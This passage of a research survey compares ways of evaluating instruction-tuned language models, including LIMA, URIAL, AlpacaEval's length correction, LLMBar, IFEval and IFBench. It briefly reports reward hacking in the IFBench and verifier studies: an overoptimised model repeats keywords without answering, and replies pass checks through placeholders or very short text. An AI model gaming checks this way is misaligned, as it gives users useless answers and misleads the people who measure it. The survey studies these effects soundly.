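That is a reasonable reading, since 30 dialogues seem far too few to teach conversation from nothing. But it also means that the original thousand examples were not enough to teach the model to converse well, even though it had done well in single-turn comparisons. The training set lacked dialogues, a kind of example that supporters of broad tuning would have told the developers to add. Each version was tested on only ten conversations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

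### Training on responses alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, replaced every instruction in LIMA's 1,030 training examples with an empty string. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2 and OLMo, on the remaining responses. This method, which they call response tuning, teaches a model what good responses look like, but not which response belongs to which request.

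AlpacaEval's model judge then chose between each model's replies and those of a copy of the same base model trained on the full instruction-response pairs, with a correction for length. The tests also included models tuned on a single narrow task.

| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
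| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Requests for short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Response tuning's win rate came close to 50 per cent, which would mean equality. The result does not depend on responses that begin by repeating the question. Slightly under 10 per cent of LIMA's responses do so, and when Hewitt and colleagues removed most of that repetition, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3 per cent. The result also does not seem to depend on instruction data in pretraining, at least for OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally include any.

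This result resembles LIMA's 43 per cent against GPT-4 only by coincidence. LIMA's figure includes ties, comes from human judges and has no length correction. GPT-4 was also one of the strongest models of the time, whereas the opponent here was a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on a thousand examples.

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to explain how training on responses alone could work, so they gave base models an instruction and compared the probabilities of two responses, one written for that instruction and one written for another. Untuned Llama-2 gave the right response the higher probability 80.4 per cent of the time, and instruction-tuned Llama-2 did so 77.4 per cent of the time. For OLMo the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 per cent. The base models could already match responses to instructions about as well as the tuned ones. They failed to answer because they gave other kinds of text, such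 as further questions, a higher probability than any answer. Response tuning makes answers in general more probable, and the model's existing ability to match responses to instructions then determines which answer it gives.

They also tried an adapter with no training. Its three handwritten rules steadily raise the probability of ending the reply, lower the probability of repeating a token, and change the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens. Multiplying these adjustments into Llama-2's own probabilities raised its win rate from 2.4 to 24.4. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10.4 and 16.3.

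Among preference-based results, this is probably the best support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the base model, the data and the judge stay the same and only the instructions are missing. It also closely matches the elicitation reading. The narrower experiments are less favourable to the hypothesis. Tuning on poems made a model answer ordinary requests in ordinary prose, but the model still lost about three in four comparisons to one tuned on varied examples. A supporter of the multitask-tuning view could attribute that gap to the variety of the examples.

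Win rates are also weak evidence of whether the answers are true. When Hewitt and colleagues asked how US states got their names, one of the models tuned on a single task wrongly wrote that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent. The reply has the form of a good answer, so whether it wins depends on how carefully the judge checks it.

### Prompting without tuning

Lin and colleagues worked without changing any model's weights. They first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama-2-chat, the tuned version of Llama-2, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in its reply, they checked which token the base model would have ranked highest, given the same text so far. The two models agreed on 77.7 per cent of tokens, and 92.2 per cent were among the base model's top three. Most of the tokens that differed concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However"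 and "Remember". The models usually agreed on tokens that stated facts.

The test somewhat overstates the base model's ability, because at every position the base model continues a reply that the tuned model began. A few opening words may be enough to make it answer the instruction rather than just continue the text. Hewitt and colleagues add that a small number of changes need not be simple. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time, but the other 5 per cent of moves could still be very hard to find. Their three rules were partly an attempt to show that the changes are simple for instruction following.

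Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains general rules for an assistant and three example questions with answers. The answers open with a greeting, give numbered points and end with a friendly summary. GPT-4 graded replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after tuning, and Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 and 4.67. The smaller Llama-2-7B did slightly worse with URIAL (4.33) than after tuning (4.47). Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning may matter less when the base model is strong.

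These differences are small on a scale that goes up to 5, and people judged most of the same pairs to be ties. The prompt also includes instructions to write well-structured, detailed and engaging answers, and three of the five qualities GPT-4 graded were almost exactly these. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL on more base models and on another benchmark, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades each turn of a two-turn conversation from 1 to 10. Only 8 per cent of Lin and colleagues' prompts had come from it. Five of the nine models show the range of results:

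| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned version | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat tuning on the first turn for only two of the nine models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. It lost on the second turn for all nine. The gap was large for Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, which is some evidence against the idea that a stronger base model needs less tuning. But the table compares URIAL with whatever tuning each model received, and developers put more work into tuning some of these models than others.

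Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues always chose the most probable next token and penalized repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Other settings badly hurt the base model's performance but barely affected the tuned model's. As with FLAN's baselines, the measured gain from tuning depends on how well researchers set up the untuned model.

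Zhao and colleagues also tried removing the questions from URIAL's prompt and leaving only the answers. The first-turn score barely changed, falling from 6.99 to 6.94 for Mistral and from 6.95 to 6.83 for Llama-3.1-8B. This fits what Hewitt and colleagues found when they trained on responses alone. With six examples instead of three, however, including the questions raised the score by 0.4 to 0.8 points. Pairing answers with the wrong questions hurt performance substantially.

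Adding examples to the prompt raised first-turn scores until they levelled off at between 10 and 30 examples. Tuning Mistral on the same data matched prompting up to about 50 examples and kept improving up to 4,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting with 20 to 30 examples did as well as tuning on about 2,000. The rise with more tuning data does not clearly contradict LIMA's flat curve, because Zhou and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models on at least 2,000 examples, which is near the top of Zhao and colleagues' range.

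Tuning did much better than prompting on the second turn, even though all its examples had one turn. Prompting with more single-turn examples made second-turn replies worse than those of the base model alone. When Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's three examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well short of the tuned version's 7.73. Prompting brings out much of what judges like in a single reply, which supports the elicitation reading. But tuning carries over better to situations its examples did not cover, which is close to the multitask-tuning view.

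The results depend on which preference test researchers use. Zhao and colleagues searched for a fourth example that would raise URIAL's MT-Bench score. For Mistral, the example they found raised that score from 7.00 to 7.52 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.22 to 7.53.

### Length and style

Judges sometimes prefer a reply for reasons unrelated to how well it follows the instruction, and length is the best-studied of these reasons. Dubois and colleagues told models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and scored them on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo's concise replies won 22.9 per cent of the time against its ordinary replies, and its verbose replies won 64.3 per cent. Adding one sentence to the prompt could change a model's win rate more than many improvements in training.

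Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both replies had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh(\Delta/\sigma)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\big)$$

Here Δ is the difference in length between the two replies and σ is its standard deviation. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The model term stands for overall quality, and the instruction term allows for some prompts being harder than others. Once the program has fitted the equation, it sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all prompts. The result still behaves like a win rate, and a model compared with itself scores 50.

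After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only between 41.9 and 51.6, and the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short replies rose from 15.8 to 30.2 and climbed 20 places, while the largest drops in rank were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dubois and colleagues think that developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer replies. A drawback of the correction is that the regression cannot always distinguish replies that are merely longer from replies that are better because they contain more of what the user asked for.

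Chatbot Arena's operators extended the same idea in 2024 and called it style control. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry regression for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. A model's strength then estimates how it would do if its replies had the same length and formatting as its rivals'.

Answer length matters to the dispute because tuning changes it. Zhou and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters, so LIMA learned from long answers. They did not correct its win rates for length, so any advantage it gained from longer answers counts as preference. Hewitt and colleagues did correct their win rates for length, which makes length an unlikely explanation for their result.

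Answer length may affect people's choices less than models' choices. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question. In a Bradley–Terry-style regression, length had no significant effect on the human choices. Two of the four model judges tested, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork, which was trained specifically as a judge, showed almost no such preference. Adding an instruction against length bias changed at most 3 per cent of the models' decisions. Experts comparing answers with citations are not typical chatbot users, so the human result may not carry over to Chatbot Arena.

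### Polished replies that ignore the instruction

Even after correcting for length, judges may not notice whether a reply does what the user asked. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar to test this. Each of its 419 items has an instruction, a reply that follows it and a reply that does not. For 100 items, they took pairs from existing preference data and kept or edited them so that one reply was objectively better. They designed the other 319 to mislead a judge.

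Misleading pairs were often built from two similar instructions. A weaker model answered the first, and a stronger source answered the second. Both replies were then judged as answers to the first instruction, so the stronger source's reply tends to read better but answers the wrong request. Pairs that ChatGPT judges mostly got right were discarded, and the rest were checked by hand. On a sample of 80 items, two experts who had not built the test agreed 94 per cent of the time, compared with 63 to 66 per cent for people in some earlier preference datasets.

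With a plain prompt, a GPT-4 judge was right on 93.5 per cent of the ordinary items and 73.1 per cent of the misleading ones. The best prompt asked the judge to prioritise the instruction and to write its own criteria and answer before comparing the replies. This raised its accuracy on the misleading items to 82.8 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help, because the reasoning often focused on the strengths of the more polished reply. A reward model trained on human preferences got only 38 per cent of the misleading items right, which is worse than chance. ChatGPT and Llama-2 also did poorly, though the selection of items was unfair to ChatGPT.

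Misleading pairs are rarer in ordinary use than in LLMBar, so GPT-4's errors need not change leaderboard rankings. They matter more when the question is whether tuning teaches anything beyond format. If judges reward a polished format, a model that has learned only the format will get a good win rate, and its developers may conclude that it needed nothing else. The SOS-Bench paper likewise found that model judges put style ahead of correctness. The preference evidence therefore supports the superficial alignment hypothesis most strongly as a claim about producing replies that people and models like.

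### Preference tests in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use these tests, as in the Olmo 3 report, and LLMBar has become a standard check on new judges. *VERA* (2026) describes a method for training small judges. On LLMBar's misleading items, it reports 64.95 per cent for a judge with 8 billion parameters and 70.18 per cent for one with 14 billion, compared with 59.63 and 57.05 per cent for the stronger of the earlier training methods. All of these scores are below the 82.8 per cent that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with a good prompt, so a small judge can still be a poor guide to whether a reply follows instructions. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, the *VERA* judges scored 57 and 62 per cent.

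Automatic tests can also be manipulated. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zheng and colleagues in which a program that gave the same output to every prompt won surprisingly often on some automatic benchmarks, so a high score on those benchmarks did not require following instructions.

Larger judges make fewer mistakes, but they tend to make the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs with known answers. It found that errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. Six leading judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones, and adding five less accurate open-weight judges raised that to nearly four. When several of the best models agree that one reply is better, they may just favor the same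 style of writing.

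## Constraint tests that a program can check

Judges can miss a broken instruction when a reply reads well. IFEval, a test by Zhou, Lu and colleagues, needs no judge because it uses only instructions that a short program can check. Researchers still report IFEval scores, often beside scores on IFBench, a harder successor. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports both. By late 2025 the best models obeyed nearly all of IFEval's constraints, but many leading models did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of constraint. A high IFEval score is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to follow instructions.

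### How IFEval works

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. Some types limit the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or ban certain words, ask for a particular language, or set a format such as a title in double angle brackets. Each type is a template with blanks to fill, so "at least 400 words" and "at most 50 words" belong to the same type. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026; not the FLAN group) reports that 305 prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three, for a total of 834 constraints.

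Zhou, Lu and colleagues chose the constraints for each prompt at random. Random constraints can conflict, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they had a language model pick out illogical prompts and removed them. They then had a language model rephrase the rest, because a tested model that scores well on one fixed wording may have learned only that wording. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

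Each constraint type has its own checking function, which takes a reply and the details of the constraint and returns true or false. For example, the function looks for a comma if commas are banned, or counts the words if there is a word limit. The same reply always gets the same verdict, whereas human or model judges may judge it differently each time.

### Four scores from the same replies

Strict scoring applies the checking function to the model's exact reply, so it can fail a reply for a trivial reason. Zhou, Lu and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the match.

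Loose scoring therefore also checks edited copies of the reply. There are three possible edits: removing the asterisks, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line (often "Hope it helps."). Each edit can be on or off, which gives eight versions, including the original. A constraint counts as followed if any version passes:

$$\mathrm{loose}(r,c) = \max_{t \in \{1,\dots,8\}} \mathrm{strict}(r_t, c)$$

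Here r is the reply, r<sub>t</sub> is its t-th version, c is the constraint, and strict(r<sub>t</sub>, c) is 1 if the version passes and 0 if it fails.

Both kinds of scoring can count the prompts in which the model followed every constraint (prompt-level accuracy) or the individual constraints it followed (instruction-level accuracy). The invented replies below show how far the four scores can differ. A slash marks a new line.

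| Request | Reply | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a pet. Use no commas. | A hamster needs very little room. | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Describe the sea. Use only lowercase letters and end with "that is all". | Sure, here it is: / the sea is cold and grey. that is all | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Explain rain in at most 12 words. | Rain is water that falls from clouds when droplets grow too heavy. / I hope that helps you! | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
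| Name some fruits in exactly three bullet points. Include the word "harvest". | • apples from the autumn harvest / • pears | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Under strict scoring, only the first of the four prompts passes in full, so prompt-level accuracy is 25 per cent. The replies follow three of the six constraints, so instruction-level accuracy is 50 per cent. Under loose scoring, the first three prompts pass (75 per cent) and the replies follow five of the six constraints (83 per cent).

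Loose scoring seems fair for the reply about the sea, whose only fault is a polite opening. But it wrongly passes the reply about rain, which has 17 words when the user allowed 12. Zhou, Lu and colleagues warn of such false positives and use the loose scores to supplement the strict ones.

The four scores are closer together in practice. For GPT-4 in late 2023 they were 76.9 (prompt-level strict), 79.3 (prompt-level loose), 83.6 (instruction-level strict) and 85.4 (instruction-level loose). Some researchers publish only the average of the four, as in *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024). GPT-4's average would be 81.3. Different papers could therefore report "IFEval scores" more than eight points apart for the same replies.

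### What the program does not check

One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words. A reply under the limit would pass even if it named the wrong person or left out the year.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, acknowledge that neither IFEval nor their own extension of it assesses how well a model does the task. They defend the design by arguing that a reply must satisfy the constraints to follow the whole prompt. That is true, but a useless reply can also satisfy them. The test also leaves out requests that a program cannot easily check, such as a request for a funny tone.

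The program that scores IFEval ignores content, so the test measures almost only format, and both sides can accept that tuning improves format. They probably disagree more about whether the improvement extends to kinds of constraints that were absent from the tuning data.

### Unfamiliar constraints

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench from 58 new constraint types. They collected some from people who use language models and wrote others to cover skills such as counting, copying and manipulating words. One type requires a response to contain two statements for every question, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. The researchers attached one or two constraints to each of 300 unpublished requests from real users, and human annotators checked that each pairing made sense.

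Models with as few as 2 billion parameters had scored above 80 per cent on IFEval, yet GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval, learning its 25 types of constraint without learning to obey constraints in general.

The gap between the two scores alone does not prove this, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints. A person would also find it harder to write in words of prime length than to avoid commas. Better evidence comes from how developers train their models. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the Nemotron-4 340B technical report, which describes making training data from IFEval's own list of constraint types.

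They also found narrow learning when they varied the numerical limits in the constraints. They trained one model on limits outside the range used in IFEval, such as 20 to 40 sentences when IFEval asked for 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own range, although the type of constraint was the same. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked about as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

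### Training with the program as judge

A program that checks constraints can also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several replies to each prompt (16 in most of Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments) and the program checks each one. Training then raises the probability of the replies that passed relative to those that failed.

Pyatkin and colleagues applied this method to an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model already trained with instruction tuning and DPO. They drew the training constraints from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, and kept IFBench's 58 types for testing.

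| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (types used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (types kept for testing) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench is the best evidence in the paper that constraint-following can generalise, but its size depends on the training set-up. When Pyatkin and colleagues compared training methods on a smaller set of prompts, the same algorithm and starting model scored only 30.6 on IFBench, a gain of about five points.

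Some of the "unseen" types are also close to the training types. Wei, Su and colleagues list constraints in both sets that put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, as well as constraints about palindromes and about how often a word may occur. FLAN and T0 had the same problem, since their held-out tasks could resemble tasks in the tuning mixture.

Other results resemble those that supporters of the multitask-tuning view reported for academic tasks. Training on more, and more varied, constraint types improved performance on IFBench. So did training on prompts with several constraints, up to five or six at once, even though IFBench prompts have at most two.

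Training on constraints also worked without a separate instruction-tuning stage. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B this way, and it scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. Its IFBench score was higher than the tuned Tülu model's, and they attribute this to having the base models reason before answering. They don't report the base models' scores before this training, because those models lack the conversation format that the tests use, so the size of the gain is unknown. Recent base models may also have seen instruction data in midtraining.

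A model can become good at obeying constraints while remaining poor at other tasks. The base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7 on IFBench after constraint training, but it won only 1.1 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and got 15.3 per cent on GSM8K. Pyatkin and colleagues also show an overoptimised model's extreme reply to a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices. The reply had to include certain keywords and highlighted sections. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the price.

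As a test of how common the problem was, GPT-4.1 graded replies against the original requests with the constraints removed. It gave higher grades to the replies that Tülu had written before constraint training. Adding a reward for replies that a preference model scored highly brought Tülu's AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but its IFBench score was then only 30, so it had lost most of its gain on unseen constraints.

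### A reward that includes a model judge

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, found less of a conflict between the two goals. They used programs to check length, keywords and format, and the language model QwQ-32B to check content and style. The reward was the average of the two results. Their training set had about 22,000 English instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

They started from the version of Tülu 3 that had been through instruction tuning but not DPO. Its prompt-level strict score on IFEval rose from 68.4 to 84.5. It also improved in situations that the training data did not cover:

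- On the third turn of multilingual conversations, the score rose from 40.3 to 54.0.
- On a test of obeying standing instructions from a developer, it rose from 33.2 to 54.7.
- On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose from 7.9 to 22.0.

Scores on GSM8K rose by nearly five points, while scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, barely changed. When Peng and colleagues removed the model judge and trained only on constraints that programs could check, the IFEval score reached just 74.7. More than three-quarters of the constraints in their data needed the judge, so removing it left much less to train on.

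The transfer to new languages and conversations is good evidence that constraint training can teach more than a list of templates. The evidence on new constraint types is weaker. Scores rose for most groups of constraints in IFEval, including some that the training data left out, but the data did cover length, keywords and format, which account for many of IFEval's types. Peng and colleagues did not use Pyatkin and colleagues' harder test. (They do cite an "IFBench", but it is a different benchmark with the same name.)

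The opposite results on AlpacaEval may come from the model judge, which rewards good content and style as well as strict instruction-following. They may also come from the starting models. Pyatkin and colleagues began with a model that DPO had already raised to a win rate of 33.5, so its win rate had further to fall. When Peng and colleagues trained a different model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, its win rate fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

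### New abilities or more frequent ones

If a model sometimes obeys a constraint before reinforcement learning, the training may only make it do so more often. Peng and colleagues gave two models many attempts at each IFEval prompt before any reinforcement learning. The share of prompts with at least one successful reply in 64 attempts was over 20 points higher than the success rate of a single attempt. This suggests that reinforcement learning had a good deal of existing ability to elicit, but it cannot show that pretraining was enough to produce that ability, because both models had already been through supervised tuning.

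Wei, Su and colleagues asked whether training with verifiable rewards also makes some successes disappear. They took 32 replies to each prompt and calculated the average success rate and the share of prompts with at least one success, which they call best@32. These two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time on each of two prompts. Its average is 20 per cent, and 32 attempts at each prompt will almost certainly include a success. If training raises the first prompt's rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second's to zero, the average rises to 45 per cent, but best@32 falls from nearly 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

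Training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics had roughly this effect on IFEval. Its average success rose by 6.5 percentage points, while its best@32 fell by 9.8. A second base model showed the same pattern, and so did both models on IFBench. After the training, the models obeyed constraints more often on average, but there were more prompts on which they never succeeded in 32 attempts.

Wei, Su and colleagues do not report best@32 on constraint tests after training on constraints, so their paper does not show whether such training narrows the range of constraints a model can obey. They did find that it narrowed what the models could do in mathematics. On problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition, the models became less likely to find a correct solution in either 4 or 32 attempts. They also increasingly began with "Answer" instead of working through the problem.

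The change was concentrated in the first few tokens. At the positions where training had changed the probabilities most, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three between 89 and 99 per cent of the time. The exception was the opening of the AIME solutions, where the trained model's most likely token had typically ranked between 14th and 18th in the base model, with an average probability below 2 per cent. The trained models were more likely to find a correct solution when forced to begin as the base model would have.

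These results mostly fit the elicitation reading. Training changed which kind of reply the model began, but the model could still solve the problems when researchers supplied a different opening. The results also give reason for caution about relying on program-checked scores. In a model judge's ratings, the share of replies that passed the checks through shortcuts, such as very short text or a string of placeholders, rose from 4.5 to 40.1 per cent during constraint training. Wei, Su and colleagues trained each model only once per setting, so the exact figures could change if they repeated the experiment.

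### Six structured examples

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can cite a much smaller intervention. In an appendix to *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues report that early versions of their model answered many questions well but could not reliably follow a requested structure. They added six examples with formatting requirements, including a product page with sections called "Highlights", "About the Product" and "How to Use", and an article turned into questions and answers.

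They then asked for a coffee shop marketing plan with five named parts. Without the six examples, the model wrote a general plan under its own headings. With them, it used all five requested headings and filled in each part, although the training data contained no marketing plans. A program that checked for the requested headings would have failed the first reply and passed the second.

Six examples are too few to teach a model what a marketing plan is or how headings work, so the model had probably learned both in pretraining. This is the hypothesis's best evidence on constraints, but it is limited, because Zhou, Liu and colleagues tried only a few questions, judged the replies themselves and published no score. Using requested headings is also easier than many of IFBench's constraints, and a model might need more training to count words or track sentence types. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning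 Data?* (2026) adds to the doubt by reporting that carefully chosen subsets of tuning data did worse on IFEval than the full set.

The multitask-tuning view would explain the earlier failure, like LIMA's trouble with conversation, by the lack of a relevant kind of example in the original data.

### Small changes to familiar prompts

IFEval includes only one version of each prompt, so a model can pass a prompt and still fail a close variant of it. Dong and colleagues tested this with an extension called IFEval++. For each of the 541 prompts, they had a language model write nine variants and used an automated check to discard faulty ones. Three variants reworded the prompt, three added a requirement that did not affect the original constraints, and three slightly changed the constraint or the task, such as changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". Their main score, reliable@10, is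 the percentage of original prompts for which the model passes both the original and all nine variants.

GPT-5 passed 95.9 per cent of the original prompts but only 78.4 per cent of the full sets. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6 to 27.9 per cent, and the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.0 to 22.2 per cent, the largest relative drop among the 46 models. Rewording alone lowered pass rates less than adding requirements did. GPT-5 passed 90.4 per cent of sets containing the original and three reworded versions, compared with 86.5 per cent when the variants had added requirements.

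Part of each drop occurs because any model that makes occasional mistakes will do worse when it has to pass ten prompts in a row. Only the rest could come from sensitivity to small changes. If GPT-5 had a 95.9 per cent chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66 per cent of the time (0.959<sup>10</sup>). Its actual score was higher, so its failures tended to fall on the same sets.

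Dong and colleagues found that further training on the general instructions used for Alpaca made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct slightly less reliable, while training on other variants of IFEval's prompts steadily improved its reliability. The model may have had little to gain from general instruction data because its developers had already tuned it. Still, the improvement came from practice on near copies of the test, which is not the broad generalisation that the multitask-tuning view predicts.

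### Instructions that go against habit

If tuning teaches a model one way of answering, the model may have trouble when a user asks for something else. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that ask for things rarely found in tuning data. Some ask for deliberate spelling mistakes or code without comments. One asks for ten pieces of advice without paragraphs or lists, and another asks the model to answer exactly five of ten easy questions correctly.

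OpenAI's o3 had the highest English score, 75.7 per cent. Qwen3-235B-Instruct came fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on this test, with an English score of 40.3. It scored 85.4 on leaving comments out of code but only 21.7 on avoiding the usual formatting. Model judges scored the replies because a program could not check many of them. On a sample with human scores, the final set of judges was right 98 per cent of the time.

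Zhang, Lei and colleagues blame the failures on "cognitive inertia" from supervised tuning. This would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a model that has learned to favour one format should have difficulty producing others. A supporter of the multitask-tuning view could reply that the tuning data lacked such requests. *Inverse IFEval* does not compare any model before and after tuning, so it cannot show that tuning caused the failures. The version of the same Qwen3 model that reasons before answering scored 54.2, which suggests that some of the habits are easy to override when the model reasons about the request first.

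## Experiments that score the same models in two ways

Most of the results so far come from different models for each measure, so they cannot show whether the measures would give different results for the same models. Three experiments from 2022 and 2023 scored related models both by preference and on tests with fixed answers. The base models are now old, but the designs still help show when changing the measure changes the result.

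### InstructGPT against models tuned on academic tasks

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well tuning on academic tasks would serve OpenAI's customers. They tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and another on the data behind T0++. The T0 collection has 96 million examples, so they cut it to about a million to match FLAN's 1.2 million. For each model, they kept the saved version that scored highest with InstructGPT's reward model, which should have improved its results with the labellers.

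The test prompts came from customers who had not contributed to the training data. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the FLAN-tuned model 78 per cent of the time and to those of the T0-tuned model 79 per cent of the time.

InstructGPT had different tuning data from these models and had also been through preference optimisation. A version of GPT-3 that was instruction-tuned on the labellers' demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, helps to separate the two effects. Labellers preferred the FLAN-tuned model to this version only 29.8 per cent of the time, and the T0-tuned model 26.8 per cent of the time. All three had the same base model and the same kind of supervised training, so the data probably explain most of the difference. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, while the FLAN and T0 models were each trained on 896,000 examples.

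Labellers also rated single replies from 1 to 7. They scored the FLAN and T0 models higher than GPT-3 with a plain prompt, and about the same as GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt. Two of the researchers had competed to write those examples, spending an hour each. By this measure, tuning on nearly a million academic examples raised scores about as much as an hour of prompt writing, which favours the elicitation reading for this kind of tuning. But labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the examples 71 per cent of the time, and to GPT-3 with the plain prompt 85 per cent of the time.

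Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why academic data did poorly. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of customers' use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. Academic datasets also tend to lack variety in the kinds of input that interest real users. Still, they suggest that the most broadly capable model would be trained on both academic and customer data.

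InstructGPT also had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. Tk-Instruct had the same advantage when it beat InstructGPT on Super-NaturalInstructions, since it had trained on requests like those in the test. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

### What preference training did to fixed-answer scores

Ouyang and colleagues give no fixed-answer scores for the FLAN and T0 models, so those models have a score on only one of the two measures. The paper does give fixed-answer scores for GPT-3 and for the models tuned on customers' prompts. The figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter versions, with no examples in the prompt.

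| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, sentence completion (accuracy) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE, inference (accuracy) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

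The models in the last two columns differ only in that InstructGPT also had further training on ordinary pretraining text. The researchers mixed this in because reinforcement learning had lowered several scores. It raised the SQuAD score by 16 points and the translation score by 10 but hardly changed labellers' preferences, so win rates alone would not have shown the large difference between the two models.

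On the first three tests, GPT-3 scored higher than InstructGPT, although people preferred InstructGPT. On RTE and HellaSwag, the scores agree with people's preference, so it is too broad to say that benchmark scores fall after preference training.

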